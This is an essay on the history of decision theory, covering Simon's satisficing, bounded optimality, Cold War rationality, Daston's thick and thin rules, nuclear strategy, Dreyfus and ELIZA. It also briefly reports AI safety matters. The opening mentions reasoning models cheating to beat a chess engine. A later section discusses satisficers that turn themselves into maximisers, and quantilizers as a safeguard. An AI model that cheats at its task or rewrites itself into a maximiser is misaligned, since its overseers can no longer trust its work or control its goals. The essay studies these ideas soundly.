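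Critics usually reply that the world is not a closed game. This is a good objection to treating the outcome as settled, but it does not make the machine safer. Defenders cannot list every possible move in an open world, and the stronger player may be better at finding the ones that others have missed. In 2025, researchers found that some reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, sometimes cheated when told to beat a strong chess engine. Unlike a chess player, whose only way out is to resign, people can also act outside the game by limiting what a system can reach or deciding not to build it.

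## Bounded rationality and satisficing

A chess player has to move before her clock runs out, so she usually plays a move that looks good enough without knowing whether it is the best. Herbert Simon thought people make most difficult decisions this way. His account, bounded rationality, describes how people choose with limited knowledge, time and computing power. He published its main ideas in two papers in 1955 and 1956.

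In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) traces the idea of bounded rationality to a study of Milwaukee's playgrounds in the mid-1930s. The school board and the city's public works department ran the playgrounds jointly, and their managers kept disagreeing about how to divide spending between maintenance and supervising play. According to Simon's economics books, they should have moved money between the two until an extra dollar did equal good in each. The managers couldn't, because nobody could measure how much good a dollar did. One saw a playground as a patch of green in a grey city, and the other saw it as a place where children could play together with adult guidance.

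### Good enough

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon pointed out that to maximise, a person would need a full list of her options, the odds of every outcome, a complete ranking of the outcomes and the ability to do the calculation. He found "a complete lack of evidence" that people can or do perform such computations in complicated choices. He admitted that the unconscious might be better at them than the conscious mind, and that his evidence was mostly everyday observation.

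He also doubted that people take their options as given. He gave students and friends a problem in which one option could lead to a large profit or ruin, depending on an event whose probability they could not calculate. They were very reluctant to keep to the options in the problem and tried to invent safer ones.

Simon replaced maximising with a search. The chooser has an aspiration level, a standard that separates satisfactory outcomes from unsatisfactory ones. She examines options one at a time and takes the first that meets the standard. Simon called this satisficing. Her aspiration level rises if good options turn up easily, and otherwise it falls or she looks for options she had not considered.

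Satisficing does not require measuring every goal on a single scale. Someone comparing jobs can set one minimum for salary, another for climate and another for prestige, and take the first job that meets them all. The person torn between nursing and the cello could choose this way without deciding how much salary the music is worth.

How much computation satisficing saves depends on the problem. In two chess positions that Simon tried, looking eight moves ahead for each side meant about 10<sup>24</sup> legal continuations, but a player who looked only for a clearly winning position had to examine fewer than 100. The saving is much smaller for the diet problem. Stigler's diet, at $39.93 a year, would satisfy someone who wanted any adequate diet under $40, but finding such a diet with the simplex method takes much the same steps as finding the cheapest one.

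### Selling a house

One of Simon's examples was the sale of a house, where the seller may have to accept or refuse each offer before she sees the next. Suppose offers fall evenly between $100,000 and $200,000, and each costs her $2,000 to wait for. She accepts the first offer of at least *t* thousand dollars. The chance that an offer is high enough is (200 − *t*)/100, so she waits for 100/(200 − *t*) offers on average. The offers she accepts average (*t* + 200)/2. In thousands of dollars, she therefore nets an average of

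(*t* + 200)/2 − 2 × 100/(200 − *t*).

| Lowest offer she accepts | Average sale price | Average number of offers | Average cost of waiting | Average net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $170,000 | $185,000 | 3.3 | $6,700 | $178,300 |
| $180,000 | $190,000 | 5 | $10,000 | $180,000 |
| $195,000 | $197,500 | 20 | $40,000 | $157,500 |

The best minimum is $180,000. Even if a buyer kept an offer of $180,000 open, the next offer would have only a 20 per cent chance of beating it, by $10,000 on average. Waiting would therefore gain the seller $2,000 on average, which is exactly what it costs. The minimum also equals the amount she nets on average, because she should accept any offer worth at least as much as continuing to wait. Simon proves a general version of this in an appendix, working backwards from the last day as Bellman did.

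To calculate the $180,000, the seller needs what Simon calls "virtually complete information" about the distribution of offers. He remarks that a seller without this information can start high, watch the offers and adjust. Suppose she starts at $190,000 and lowers her minimum by $5,000 after each refusal. If offers fall between $100,000 and $200,000, she nets about $177,200 on average. If they fall between $100,000 and $160,000, she nets about $127,800, well below the $144,500 that a fully informed seller would get. But a seller who wrongly assumed the higher range and held out for $180,000 in this weaker market would never sell.

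### Is satisficing only optimisation with search costs?

George Stigler published a theory of search in 1961 in which a buyer looks at used cars until another look would cost more than it is worth. On this view, satisficing is just maximising with the cost of search included. The house sale seems to support this, since the seller's optimal rule is to accept the first offer that meets a minimum price, as a satisficer would. Radner's mid-1970s lecture *Satisficing* notes that the optimal rule takes this form whenever offers are independent, their odds are known and constant, and each costs the same to obtain.

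Simon complained that Stigler had poured the idea of search back into "the old bottle of classical utility maximization". A buyer who weighs the cost of searching further against its value must estimate both, even though the situation may already be too complicated for her to calculate.

Radner adds that in some fairly simple problems the optimal rule is not an aspiration level. Suppose a seller knows that her town is one of two kinds. In one, every buyer offers $120,000. In the other, half offer $150,000 and half offer $200,000. If her first offer is $120,000, she should accept it, because no better offer will come. If it is $150,000, she should refuse it, because she can expect $200,000 before long. No minimum price would have her accept $120,000 in the first case and refuse $150,000 in the second.

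If the seller tries to optimise her method of searching, as an economist might suggest, she then has to choose a method for choosing methods, and so on. Radner concludes that at some level it stops being useful to assume that people search optimally, which seems right. An observer who knows all the odds can often describe a satisficer as a maximiser with search costs, but the satisficer can't use that description to decide what to do.

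### Fit to the environment

In a 1956 paper, Simon asked how simple a rule can be and still work in a given environment. He imagined a creature looking for food. Suppose one place in 10,000 has food, each move brings 1,000 new places into view, and the creature can make 100 moves before it starves. The chance that it sees no food in time is 0.9999<sup>100,000</sup>, or about 1 in 22,000. The creature can safely wander at random until it sees food and then go straight there. Where food is ten times scarcer, the same rule leads to starvation 37 per cent of the time.

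According to Miłkowski's *Models of Environment* (2016), Simon acknowledged that his account resembled the robots of Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist whose simple machines navigated by reacting to light and obstacles. Simon thought that evolution also satisfices. In a passage from his autobiography quoted in *Simon's Models of My Life*, he argues that the theory of natural selection predicts only that survivors will be fitter than the competitors they beat.

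Radner proved something similar about managers who spend their time "putting out fires", always working on whichever activity is doing worst. In his model, an activity improves on average while the manager attends to it and declines while she doesn't. If any way of dividing her attention gives all the activities a chance of surviving, putting out fires does too, though not necessarily the best chance.

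### Workable rules for the military

Simon developed these ideas inside the institutions whose theories he was criticising. He learned linear programming at Cowles, according to INFORMS's *Brief Biography*. The 1955 paper grew out of discussions in the summer of 1952 with four colleagues, including Norman Dalkey, who had earlier clarified von Neumann and Morgenstern's hidden axiom. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon 1953), the version he wrote as a RAND consultant, leaves the seller's choice of a minimum price for a later paper. He worked out that pricing problem with Cowles, under a contract from the Office of Naval Research.

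The armed forces had practical reasons to pay for such work. Elkus points out that early computers were so limited that their users had to limit their calculations. In *The Cold War Hot House for Modeling Strategies at the Carnegie Institute*, Klein finds that military needs led researchers to model rational planning mathematically, but also forced them to keep within what they could compute. In *Implementation Rationality*, Klein (2015) describes economists in RAND's logistics department who derived optimal rules for supplying the Air Force in the early 1950s, but were often frustrated when others resisted putting them into practice.

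Simon worked on a similar problem at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, where he had moved in 1949. A factory with fluctuating orders has to decide how much to produce and how many people to employ. Dynamic programming could solve this in principle, but the computation was often unmanageable. Simon and three colleagues therefore assumed that costs rise with the square of gaps such as the one between actual and ideal stock. The best decision is then a weighted sum that a clerk can calculate, and only the average of future orders matters. If next month's orders are equally likely to be 80 or 120, the managers can plan as if they will be 100. But the method assumes that having 20 items too few costs as much as having 20 too many, even if a shortage would lose customers. Simon saw the result as optimal for a simplified world and at best satisfactory for the real factory.

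*How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind*, which Klein co-wrote, treats bounded rationality as part of Cold War rationality. On this view, Simon's dissent changed the rules, but rationality still consisted of rules that a machine could follow. This description fits his models, because once someone has chosen an aspiration level, a way of adjusting it and an order of search, a programmer can write them down. Simon did much the same in his chess program. He also hoped that new definitions of rationality would help people design and use computers.

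It is less fair to some of his other work. The Milwaukee managers disagreed about what a playground was for, and no rule for adjusting aspiration levels would have settled that. *AI has limits, even if many AI people can't see them* quotes a passage from *The Sciences of the Artificial* in which Simon wrote that people who design cities or economies must give up trying to optimise "some hypothesized utility function". He suggested valuing city planning partly as an activity residents could join.

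### Bounded optimality

In 1971 I. J. Good gave the name "type II" rationality to maximising expected utility while accounting for the time and effort of thinking. A chess program that met this ideal would stop analysing a position as soon as further analysis was worth less than the time it took. But working out which analysis is worthwhile also takes time, and Russell and Subramanian point out that it is often harder than choosing the move.

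They proposed judging whole programs instead of single decisions. An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program that its machine could run would do better in its environment. If V(*l*, M, E) is how well program *l* does on machine M in environment E, the designer should choose

the *l* that maximises V(*l*, M, E), among all the programs that M can run.

They illustrate this with a machine that sorts mail. Suppose a quick routine reads 80 per cent of addresses correctly in half a second, and a careful one reads 95 per cent correctly in two seconds. Half the letters must move on after one second and the rest after three. The quick routine alone sorts 80 per cent of the letters correctly. The careful one finishes in time for only half of them, so it sorts 47.5 per cent of all the letters correctly. A program that runs the quick routine first, and then the careful one if there is time, sorts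 87.5 per cent correctly. The designer can work this out in advance, so the machine doesn't have to calculate how long to spend on each letter.

Computing limits can also change what is rational in a game such as the 100-round prisoner's dilemma, in which perfectly rational players always defect. Russell and Subramanian cite Abraham Neyman's theorem that players with limited memory can have an essentially cooperative equilibrium. In the simplest case, a player can't save its defection for the final round because it can't count to 100.

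Psychologists apply the same approach to people under the name resource-rational analysis. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, who set out the method in 2020, ask which way of thinking would be best for a mind with limited time and computing power, and compare the answer with how people think. The method has been applied to anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay too close to the number they started from. Suppose a person's first guess is off by 40, and each adjustment halves the error but takes effort that she weighs the same as 4 units of error. Her first three adjustments reduce the error by 20, 10 and 5. A fourth would reduce it by only 2.5, so she should stop while she is still off by 5. This is a plausible account of some biases, but researchers need separate evidence of how much weight people give to effort, because a researcher who could choose that weight after seeing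 people's answers could explain almost any mistake as rational.

### Satisficers that build maximisers

Some AI safety researchers hoped that satisficing would make machines less dangerous. A machine designed to make as many paper clips as possible always has a use for more metal, whereas one designed to make ten could stop at ten. Capping the machine's utility at ten paper clips is not enough to make it stop, because a maximiser would keep recounting and guarding them to slightly raise the probability that it has ten.

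Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, considered a different design in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). His machine's goal is met once its expected number of paper clips reaches a target. If the target is nine, a 90 per cent chance of having made ten is enough. The machine could meet this goal by working out a plan for making paper clips, or by turning itself into a maximiser, which would make at least as many on average. The second way may be easier for a machine that can rewrite its own program, and Armstrong concluded that people should assume satisficers are as dangerous as maximisers.

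He shows that a satisficer may become a maximiser, but not that it will. Any plan that meets the target is satisfactory, so the outcome depends on which plan the machine finds first. Simon had noticed the same gap in his own theory. Buyers arrive at a house in a definite order, but he could not predict which of two winning chess moves a player would examine first. A machine that starts with ordinary ways of making paper clips will probably stop at one of them. The danger is greater when the target is too high for ordinary plans to meet.

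### Quantilizers

In a 2016 paper, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group in California, proposed controlling which plans a machine is likely to choose. Her "quantilizer" starts from a base distribution, which gives each possible action a probability, such as the probability that a person would take it. It ranks the actions by expected utility and keeps the best ones until their probabilities add up to a fraction *q*. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their original probabilities. Apart from a possible adjustment at the cut-off,

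probability of an action = (its base probability) / *q* if it is in the top fraction, and 0 otherwise.

Dantzig's attempt to plan his diet by computer shows how this could help. Suppose a person is equally likely to choose any of 10,000 menus, and the menu that scores highest for fullness contains a dangerous amount of salt. A maximiser always picks that menu. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 picks at random from the 1,000 highest-scoring menus, so the chance of picking the dangerous one is 1 in 1,000. With *q* = 0.01, the average score is higher, but the chance of picking the dangerous menu rises to 1 in 100.

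Because no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the base distribution, the average harm is at most 1/*q* times as large. This is true of any kind of harm, including kinds the designers have not thought of. Developers of language models use a related method when they have a model write ten answers and a scoring program select the best. No answer can become more than ten times as likely as it would be if the model wrote only one.

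The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. If one menu in ten is dangerous, every menu in the top tenth could be dangerous. Risks also accumulate when a machine acts repeatedly. Someone who takes a new menu every day from the quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 has a 63 per cent chance of getting the dangerous one within 1,000 days.

Quantilizers also offer little protection on tasks at which people almost never succeed. If only one plan in a million from the base distribution would work, the designers must set *q* close to one in a million to have a good chance of success. A disaster that people would cause once in a million attempts could then become a certainty without violating the guarantee.

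## The historians' argument that rules replaced judgment

Expected utility, satisficing and quantilizers can lead to different choices, but a programmer can write each as rules for a machine to follow. Paul Erickson, Judy Klein, Lorraine Daston, Rebecca Lemov, Thomas Sturm and Michael Gordin, most of them historians of science, argue in *How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind* that all the varieties of Cold War rationality shared this feature. They say that older ideas of reason included judgment and treated mechanical rule-following as the least intelligent part of thinking, but that after 1945 rule-following became the model of rationality.

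### How calculation lost its prestige

In 1971 Morgenstern was collecting material for a history of game theory and asked a Princeton philosopher for the source of a passage by Gottfried Leibniz, the seventeenth-century philosopher who had imagined ending arguments with the words "Let us calculate, Sir". Others looked for a precursor in the Marquis de Condorcet, who calculated how small a citizen's risk of being wrongly convicted should be. Condorcet compared it with a risk that anyone would take without hesitation, such as crossing from Dover to Calais in calm weather on a sound boat with a competent crew.

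*How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind* argues that these ancestors of Cold War rationality look related only in hindsight, since the early probabilists did not connect utility with mechanical calculation. That is fair to Condorcet, whose arithmetic rested on a judgment about which risks sensible people ignore. But Howard's black pill, a thought experiment from decision analysis, rests on a similar judgment about how much money someone would accept to take a small risk of death. The break with the Enlightenment therefore looks sharper in game theory than in decision analysis.

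Calculation was once considered demanding intellectual work. The astronomer Johannes Kepler did his own calculations and complained about them endlessly, Daston told Desai-Geller in *What Are Rules For?*. Calculation lost prestige when large observatories, and then the French revolutionary government, divided it into small steps. The government wanted hundreds of thousands of new logarithms, numbers that let people multiply by adding. Gaspard de Prony, who ran the project, had read Adam Smith's account of a pin factory, where workers made far more pins by each doing one step. He broke the calculation into additions and subtractions and hired out-of-work servants from aristocratic households to do them.

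Square numbers can be calculated by addition alone. The squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 are 3, 5 and 7 apart, and each gap is 2 more than the last. A clerk who has never heard of squares can find the next one by adding 2 to 7 to get 9, then adding 9 to 16 to get 25. Logarithms follow a pattern of this kind only approximately and over short stretches, so a mathematician has to decide how long each stretch can be before the errors matter.

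*Critique of Pure Mindlessness*, Heron's essay on Daston's later work, reports that among workers hired to calculate, those who knew the least mathematics made the fewest mistakes. The English inventor Charles Babbage concluded that a machine could do the work, and that calculation therefore needed little intelligence. Observatories later hired educated women to calculate because they could pay them half as much.

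Logicians restored the algorithm's reputation in the early twentieth century, when they made it the model for mathematical proof. The Soviet mathematician A. A. Markov (Markov decision processes are named after his father) required an algorithm to leave nothing to the user's discretion, to work for a range of starting data and to reach a result. Computers then made algorithms far more useful. The six historians think these developments don't fully explain why economists, psychologists and strategists wanted to define rationality in terms of algorithms, and they look to the Cold War for the rest of the explanation.

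### Flood's babysitting auction

In 1952 Merrill Flood, one of the inventors of the prisoner's dilemma, auctioned a babysitting job to his three teenage children. The job would go to whoever asked for the least money. Flood allowed them to form coalitions if they told him how they reached their agreement. If two of them had promised not to bid, the third could have asked for a high fee and shared it. After a week they had not reached an agreement, and the winning bid was ninety cents.

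Flood calculated the payoffs and found the teenager's ninety-cent bid grossly irrational. He compared the children's mistake with that of nations that go to war because they cannot split the difference. *How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind* opens its first chapter with this story to show how widely RAND's researchers expected one idea of rationality to apply. Flood's payoffs presumably counted only money, but a teenager who would rather work for ninety cents than see a sibling get the job has violated none of the utility axioms.

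Flood already doubted that game theory was much use outside simple parlour games, but the historians argue that he and his colleagues still assumed that rationality, whatever it turned out to be, would consist of rules. They quote von Neumann and Morgenstern, who expected a description of rational behaviour to be "a complete set of rules of behavior in all conceivable situations". They also quote Jacob Marschak of the Cowles Commission, who wanted new rules that would "'prolong' logic and arithmetic into the realm of decision". Marschak defined rational behaviour as following all these rules.

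The quotations are good evidence that these writers defined rationality by rules, but weaker evidence that the rules were mechanical. The algorithm for long division determines every step, whereas the independence axiom only rules out certain combinations of choices, much as logic rules out holding two contradictory beliefs without showing which is false. The walker with the umbrella could obey all of Marschak's rules and still have to decide how much she minds getting wet. The historians blur this difference by counting both game strategies and the consistency of utilities as "algorithmic rules".

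### Thick and thin rules

Daston's work with the group on Cold War rationality led her to write *Rules* (2022), a history that begins in antiquity. She calls a rule thick if it comes with examples and exceptions and people are expected to use discretion in applying it, and thin if they are expected to do exactly as it says. A London Review of Books review, also titled *Rules*, compares a thick rule to a pasta recipe for someone who can already cook, which doesn't need to mention getting out a saucepan. A ban on taking shaving foam on a flight is a thin rule.

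Daston's main example of a thick rule is the sixth-century *Rule of Saint Benedict*, whose 73 chapters regulate when monks get up, pray and eat. Chapter 40 says one cup of wine a day should be enough, but lets the superior grant more if the place, the work or the summer heat requires it. Heron explains that a superior who does this is still following the rule, because his discretion is part of it.

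Arithmetic had thick rules too. A fifteenth-century problem asks what 20 Avignon florins are worth if 3 of them are worth 2 royal francs. By the Rule of Three, the answer is 20 × 2 / 3, or 13⅓ francs. If 3 men dig a ditch in 2 days, a student who applied the same rule to 20 men would conclude that they need 13⅓ days, when they need about a third of a day. Students had to work through many examples to learn which problems were alike.

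*An Order, Most Fixed* quotes Daston's statement that algorithms assume a stable world "in which all possibilities can be foreseen". This is close to Savage's description of a small world. Such stability takes work to create and can disappear quickly. Daston told Desai-Geller that she had first planned a familiar story of modern life moving from thick rules to thin ones, but gave it up when the pandemic grounded aircraft and upset everyday rules within a week. British officials in India also had to keep adjusting rules written for Victorian London. Jotwell notes, too, that she does not claim a clean transition between thick and thin rules. Her later book therefore gives a less dramatic account than the earlier one, describing judgment as less necessary while conditions are stable and needed again when they change.

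### Deterrence without understanding

Daston sees a particular reason for thin rules in the nuclear standoff, where each side wanted its opponent to know how it would respond to any move and to believe that the response would be automatic. S. M. Amadae makes a much stronger claim in *Computable Rationality, NUTS, and the Nuclear Leviathan* (2018), arguing that game theory suited the planning of nuclear war because it removed the need for a thinking subject who understands the problem.

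She contrasts two nuclear policies. Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), each side keeps its weapons to answer a nuclear attack. Under nuclear utilization targeting selection (NUTS), a country prepares to fight and win a nuclear war at every level. She says that most Americans think their country follows MAD, but that in practice it follows NUTS.

Amadae traces the preference for NUTS to a problem with threats. Once an enemy has destroyed a country, retaliating does the victims no good. A rational government would therefore not retaliate, and an enemy who knows this will not believe the threat. The philosopher Gregory Kavka described a similar puzzle. A being that can predict behaviour offers someone a million dollars if she intends today to drink a toxin tomorrow. The toxin would make her ill for a day, and she would receive the money before she had to drink it. She knows she would then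 have no reason to drink, so it is hard to see how she can form the intention. Some strategists concluded that a country could make its nuclear threats believable only by preparing to win the war it was threatening.

In Amadae's view, anyone who understood what such a war meant would find these preparations senseless, but people can follow the theory's instructions without understanding this. Her argument does not show that the theory requires the policy. In Zagare's version of the game, the threat to retaliate is believable because the side making it prefers war to defeat. Schelling suggested that a threat could work if it created a risk of war that neither side fully controlled. Amadae names Schelling, Robert Jervis and Steven Brams as experts in game theory who favoured restraint, although she thinks strategists have not managed to sustain that position within rational choice theory. These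 exceptions suggest that the theory's recommendations depend heavily on the payoffs and moves an analyst chooses, and choosing them well requires some understanding of nuclear war.

Her argument is stronger when applied to the systems for launching weapons. Planners expected a war to kill commanders and cut communications, so they wanted orders that people or machines could still carry out. There might then be nobody left to judge whether the situation was one the planners had in mind.

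Amadae also draws on Philip Mirowski, a historian of economics whose *Machine Dreams* (2002) connects postwar economics with the computer. She quotes his remark that it is now commonplace to believe "that the mind is nothing more than a machine". Babbage had concluded from seeing a machine calculate that calculation took little intelligence, whereas many postwar researchers concluded that intelligence might be a kind of calculation. According to Foka-Kavalieraki, Mirowski calls the scientists who combined people and machines in a single system "cyborgs".

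### One tradition or several?

*How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind* concedes that its subjects never formed a school or even a unified programme. Simon and Schelling were dissenters, and even Morgenstern wondered whether cooperation might be more natural than conflict. The book's case for grouping them under one label depends on their shared belief in algorithmic rules.

Some of its own examples fit that definition poorly. The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed ending the arms race through a series of small conciliatory steps, each meant to invite a response from the other side. A government following his advice would have to judge which steps were safe and what counted as a response. At Harvard, Robert Bales put small groups in a room with microphones while observers sorted everything they said or did into twelve categories, such as "shows tension". A reviewer of *How Reason Almost Lost Its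 Mind* in *History of the Human Sciences* notes that this research apparently neither sought nor produced rules for making decisions. The reviewer praises the book for showing how varied the work was, but complains that it often treats rational choice theory as the standard case.

Foka-Kavalieraki objects instead that historians leave out the Chicago economists Milton Friedman and Gary Becker. They also assumed that people choose rationally, but they judged a theory by its predictions and distrusted the axiomatic style. Mirowski tried to connect the Chicago economists to the military tradition through Columbia's wartime Statistical Research Group, where Friedman and George Stigler worked, but he too found a "chasm" between the two. Chicago economists also tended to trust people to judge their own interests. Richard Posner, for instance, thought a court should usually enforce what the parties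 to a contract had intended, even if an economist considered the terms inefficient. The omission weakens the case for blaming Cold War rationality for everything later called rational choice, though it does not damage an argument about RAND and its neighbours.

Foka-Kavalieraki adds that the most forceful early critics of rational choice, including Simon, Kahneman, Tversky and Amartya Sen, came from the axiomatic side. This counts against the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's summary of the project as the replacement of "the self-critical judgments of reason" by algorithmic rules, since the axiomatic tradition had plenty of self-criticism. The historians can answer that the critics often proposed better rules, as Simon did, or kept the old ones as a standard for measuring mistakes. That answer does not apply to Allais, who denied that a list of axioms could settle what is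 rational.

The six historians place the end of the consensus in the late 1970s. By then, as Goederle (2016) explains in *Erickson et al.: How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind*, experiments had shown that people's behavior departed from the formal standards. Amadae thinks the idea has spread since then, to biology, law and public policy. The wide use of game theory in those fields supports her, although a biologist can use it to model evolution without taking a view on how people should reason.

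### Why it caught on

The book explains the end of the consensus more fully than its beginning. In *The historical contingency of rationality*, van Dongen (2014) credits the book with pointing to mathematical logic, computers, growing bureaucracies and military money, but still finds it puzzling that people expected game theory to work in so many settings, including war rooms, when it had very few practical successes.

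Van Dongen suggests that powerful people liked its early conclusions. The physicist Niels Bohr thought the atomic bomb required openness between nations and peace negotiations. Winston Churchill distrusted him, and by 1950 Bohr had lost all access to political leaders. Von Neumann headed a committee that called in 1954 for long-range nuclear missiles, and President Eisenhower gave him a medal two years later. Neither Bohr nor von Neumann could prove his case, and van Dongen thinks what they recommended mattered more than how they reasoned.

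Van Dongen calls this only a hypothesis, and the comparison is a weak test of it. Churchill would have regarded Bohr as a security risk however he argued, because Bohr had stayed in touch with a physicist in the Soviet Union. Two episodes at RAND offer some further support. The Air Force rejected Paxson's calculation when it favoured the wrong bomber. In 1963, according to Foka-Kavalieraki, RAND suppressed a report in which the Chicago economist Ronald Coase proposed auctioning radio frequencies, because it went against RAND's interests. Evidently, people could still reject a formal analysis when they disliked its answer.

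### Where the judgment went

The people who paid for the analysis had kept their own judgment, and many analysts expected them to. According to a Reviews in History review of William Thomas's 2015 book *Rational Action*, the British physicist Patrick Blackett said in 1941 that officers, not scientists, ultimately defined what made a decision more rational. Thomas argues that systems analysts later had a similar aim. In his account, they assumed that an officer's decision already had some logic behind it and used mathematics to look for errors in that logic, but never meant to replace the officer's thinking. In his reply to the review, he suggests that historians of science may have an unconscious stake in portraying such people as naive, because it makes the historians the authorities on how to use science.

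Thomas is persuasive about what the analysts intended. But people who intend to assist judgment can still displace it, so it matters how writing a rule affects judgment.

Suppose a monastery replaced the abbot's discretion over wine with a table that allowed one cup a day, or two if the temperature passed 30 degrees. The monk who pours the wine would no longer need judgment, but whoever wrote the table would have needed it to decide that heat mattered and that 30 degrees was the right threshold. In this sense, the judgment has moved from the person applying the rule to the person who wrote it. De Prony likewise moved judgment from the people doing the sums to the person who planned them.

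Taken literally, the claim that rules replaced judgment is too strong, because most of the methods in this history moved judgment rather than removing it. Analysts had to choose Savage's small world and Hitch's criterion, and the hurricane study required a price for the blame that seeding might bring. According to the *History of the Human Sciences* review of *How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind*, even the book's ideal algorithm comes from breaking down what a person of "seasoned experience and proven judgment" does.

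Moving judgment still has drawbacks. The abbot can see that a monk is ill, but whoever wrote the table had to decide beforehand. The decision also becomes harder to notice, since a reader who sees only that seeding saves $5 million may not ask who put a dollar value on blame. Judgment can also move to a step where hardly anyone exercises it, as Hitch found with the choice of payoff functions.

The same reviewer finds no clear answer in the book to what kind of reason the historians would prefer. Daston's abbot is a partial answer, but his monks depend on him being wise and fair. A thin rule would deprive them of a good abbot's judgment, but it would also protect them from a bad abbot. Daston herself told Desai-Geller that life under a ruler bound only by his own whims would be worse than life under rules that nobody understands.

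The practical difference is whether anyone can still depart from the rule when a case does not fit it. The generals who turned down Paxson's bombers could, and so could officials reading the hurricane study. *How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind* quotes the phrase "no authority to deviate" to describe a human computer working through a table of instructions, but a supervisor could check the results and order the work redone. If a retaliation system worked without people, no one could exercise judgment after the planners had finished their work.

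## Judgment against calculation in the critique of computing

Since the 1960s, critics of computing have objected to giving machines decisions that call for judgment, and a retaliation system that ran without people would be an extreme case. Critics have claimed that machines cannot judge, that machines should not judge even if they can, and that people who rely on machines forget how to judge. Each claim needs different evidence. Suppose a parole board uses a program to predict which prisoners will reoffend. Records of past prisoners can show whether the program predicts better than the board, but they can't settle whether a program ought to decide anyone's release. Finding out whether board members are losing their skill would require testing them without the program.

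### Reason without ends

Much of the vocabulary for the second claim came from Max Horkheimer, a German philosopher in exile in the United States. In *Eclipse of Reason* (1947), he contrasted an older idea of reason, which could show people which aims were worth having, with a modern one, which only finds the means to aims they already have. The modern idea is now usually called instrumental reason. Horkheimer argued that a society left with only this idea can't criticise its own aims, and that saying freedom is better than oppression then has no more standing than saying red is more beautiful than blue.

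The utility axioms fit his description because they treat the spoon collector and the doctor alike. Herbert Simon would not have disputed this, since he wrote in 1983 that reason is a gun for hire that can serve any goal, good or bad.

Horkheimer went too far, because people routinely use instrumental reason to criticise aims. Most aims serve other aims, so a playground manager who wants more grass for the children's sake can find out that it does nothing for them. But this kind of criticism cannot assess aims that serve no further aim. Horkheimer needed to explain how reason could choose among those, and he was better at lamenting the loss of that kind of reason than at explaining how it could work.

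Anatol Rapoport, a mathematician who worked on game theory, made a similar complaint about nuclear strategy in *Strategy and Conscience* (1964). He objected that strategists had no record of nuclear wars from which to estimate probabilities, and no defensible way to assign a utility to millions of deaths. He also thought that strategists take the conflict for granted when they ask how to do well against an opponent. Someone acting from conscience may refuse to take part, whatever the payoff.

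Savage's followers could answer that a degree of belief does not require a record of past cases, but a strategist's numbers might then be as inaccurate as a 1 per cent chance of rain in Manchester. His followers could also represent a person's refusal to do something by giving that act a very low utility, but the theory would then record a decision the person had already reached in some other way.

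### Alchemy at RAND

Hubert Dreyfus argued that digital computers could not do what human judgment does. His brother Stuart, who had written a book on dynamic programming with Bellman, worked at RAND. Brey (2001) explains that RAND recruited Hubert through Stuart as a consultant on its AI research. Paul Armer, who hired Hubert, had expected an impartial critic and delayed Hubert's paper. According to the Wikipedia article *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, Armer eventually decided that disliking the conclusion "was no reason not to publish it".

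Dreyfus's *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) described a pattern of early success followed by stagnation. For example, the chess program by Newell, Shaw and Simon lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960, three years after Simon had predicted a computer champion within ten years. Dreyfus thought such programs failed because they lacked three human abilities that programmers could not reproduce.

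Hubert Dreyfus used the term "fringe consciousness" for a background awareness of things one is not examining. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, jockey and past performance. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just quarrelled with the owner. A program could never finish checking every such possibility, but if it ignored them all, it would sometimes miss the fact that mattered.

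The second ability is telling what is essential in a problem from what is not. A programmer could write a planning program to do this, but that program would itself need a way to decide what was essential, and so on without end, unless a person stepped in.

The third is tolerating ambiguity. A programmer defining "danger" in chess has to specify whether a piece has defenders, who is ahead and whether a forced mate is coming, but some of those terms depend on which pieces are in danger. A human player avoids this circular definition by making the idea only as precise as the next move requires.

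Dreyfus then sorted intelligent activities by how far a program could go.

| Kind of activity | Examples | Program he thought possible |
|---|---|---|
| Associative | Memorising nonsense syllables, translating word by word | Lists and decision trees |
| Non-formal | Riddles, ordinary language, everyday problems | None |
| Simple formal | Noughts and crosses, checkers, elementary logic | A complete algorithm, or a limited search |
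| Complex formal | Chess, Go, harder mathematics | Selective search, with limited success |

Dreyfus compared AI researchers to alchemists who had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and went on trying to make gold. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked his arguments as a "budget of fallacies". An MIT chess program beat Dreyfus in 1967. He had written only that no program could yet play even amateur chess, but he had also predicted that there would always be games that people could win and machines could not. Deep search has since disproved that prediction almost entirely.

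Dreyfus's record on language is mixed. He allowed that a different sort of machine might succeed, and quoted Shannon's suggestion of a computer whose single components would not "carry out simple, easily described functions". In a later essay, Dreyfus and Dreyfus described a rival school of AI that simulated networks of neurons and modeled intelligence on learning rather than problem solving. Modern language models come from that school. Nobody writes rules telling them which facts matter in a conversation, so Dreyfus was largely right about the programming methods of his day. But these models run on digital computers, which he had thought unable to cope with ordinary language.

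### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA in the mid-1960s. In its best-known form, the program imitated a psychotherapist who mostly turns a patient's remarks into questions. If someone typed "I am worried about my brother", the program could match the pattern "I am …", change "my" to "your", and ask "How long have you been worried about your brother?" When it found no matching pattern, it used a stock phrase such as "Please go on".

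*Joseph Weizenbaum*, a set of lecture slides from the University of St Andrews, lists the reactions that shocked Weizenbaum: people wanted private conversations with his program, some believed it had solved the problem of understanding language, and therapists proposed automated treatment. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues suggested that one computer system might handle several hundred patients an hour.

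In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum distinguished deciding, a computation that a programmer can in principle write down, from choosing, which depends on judgment and on what a person values. He rejected John McCarthy's view that people could tell a computer everything a judge knows. McCarthy had said, as quoted in Spectrum Computing's *Idle Worship*, that only the lack of a strong enough logical calculus kept researchers from "formalizing every aspect of the real world".

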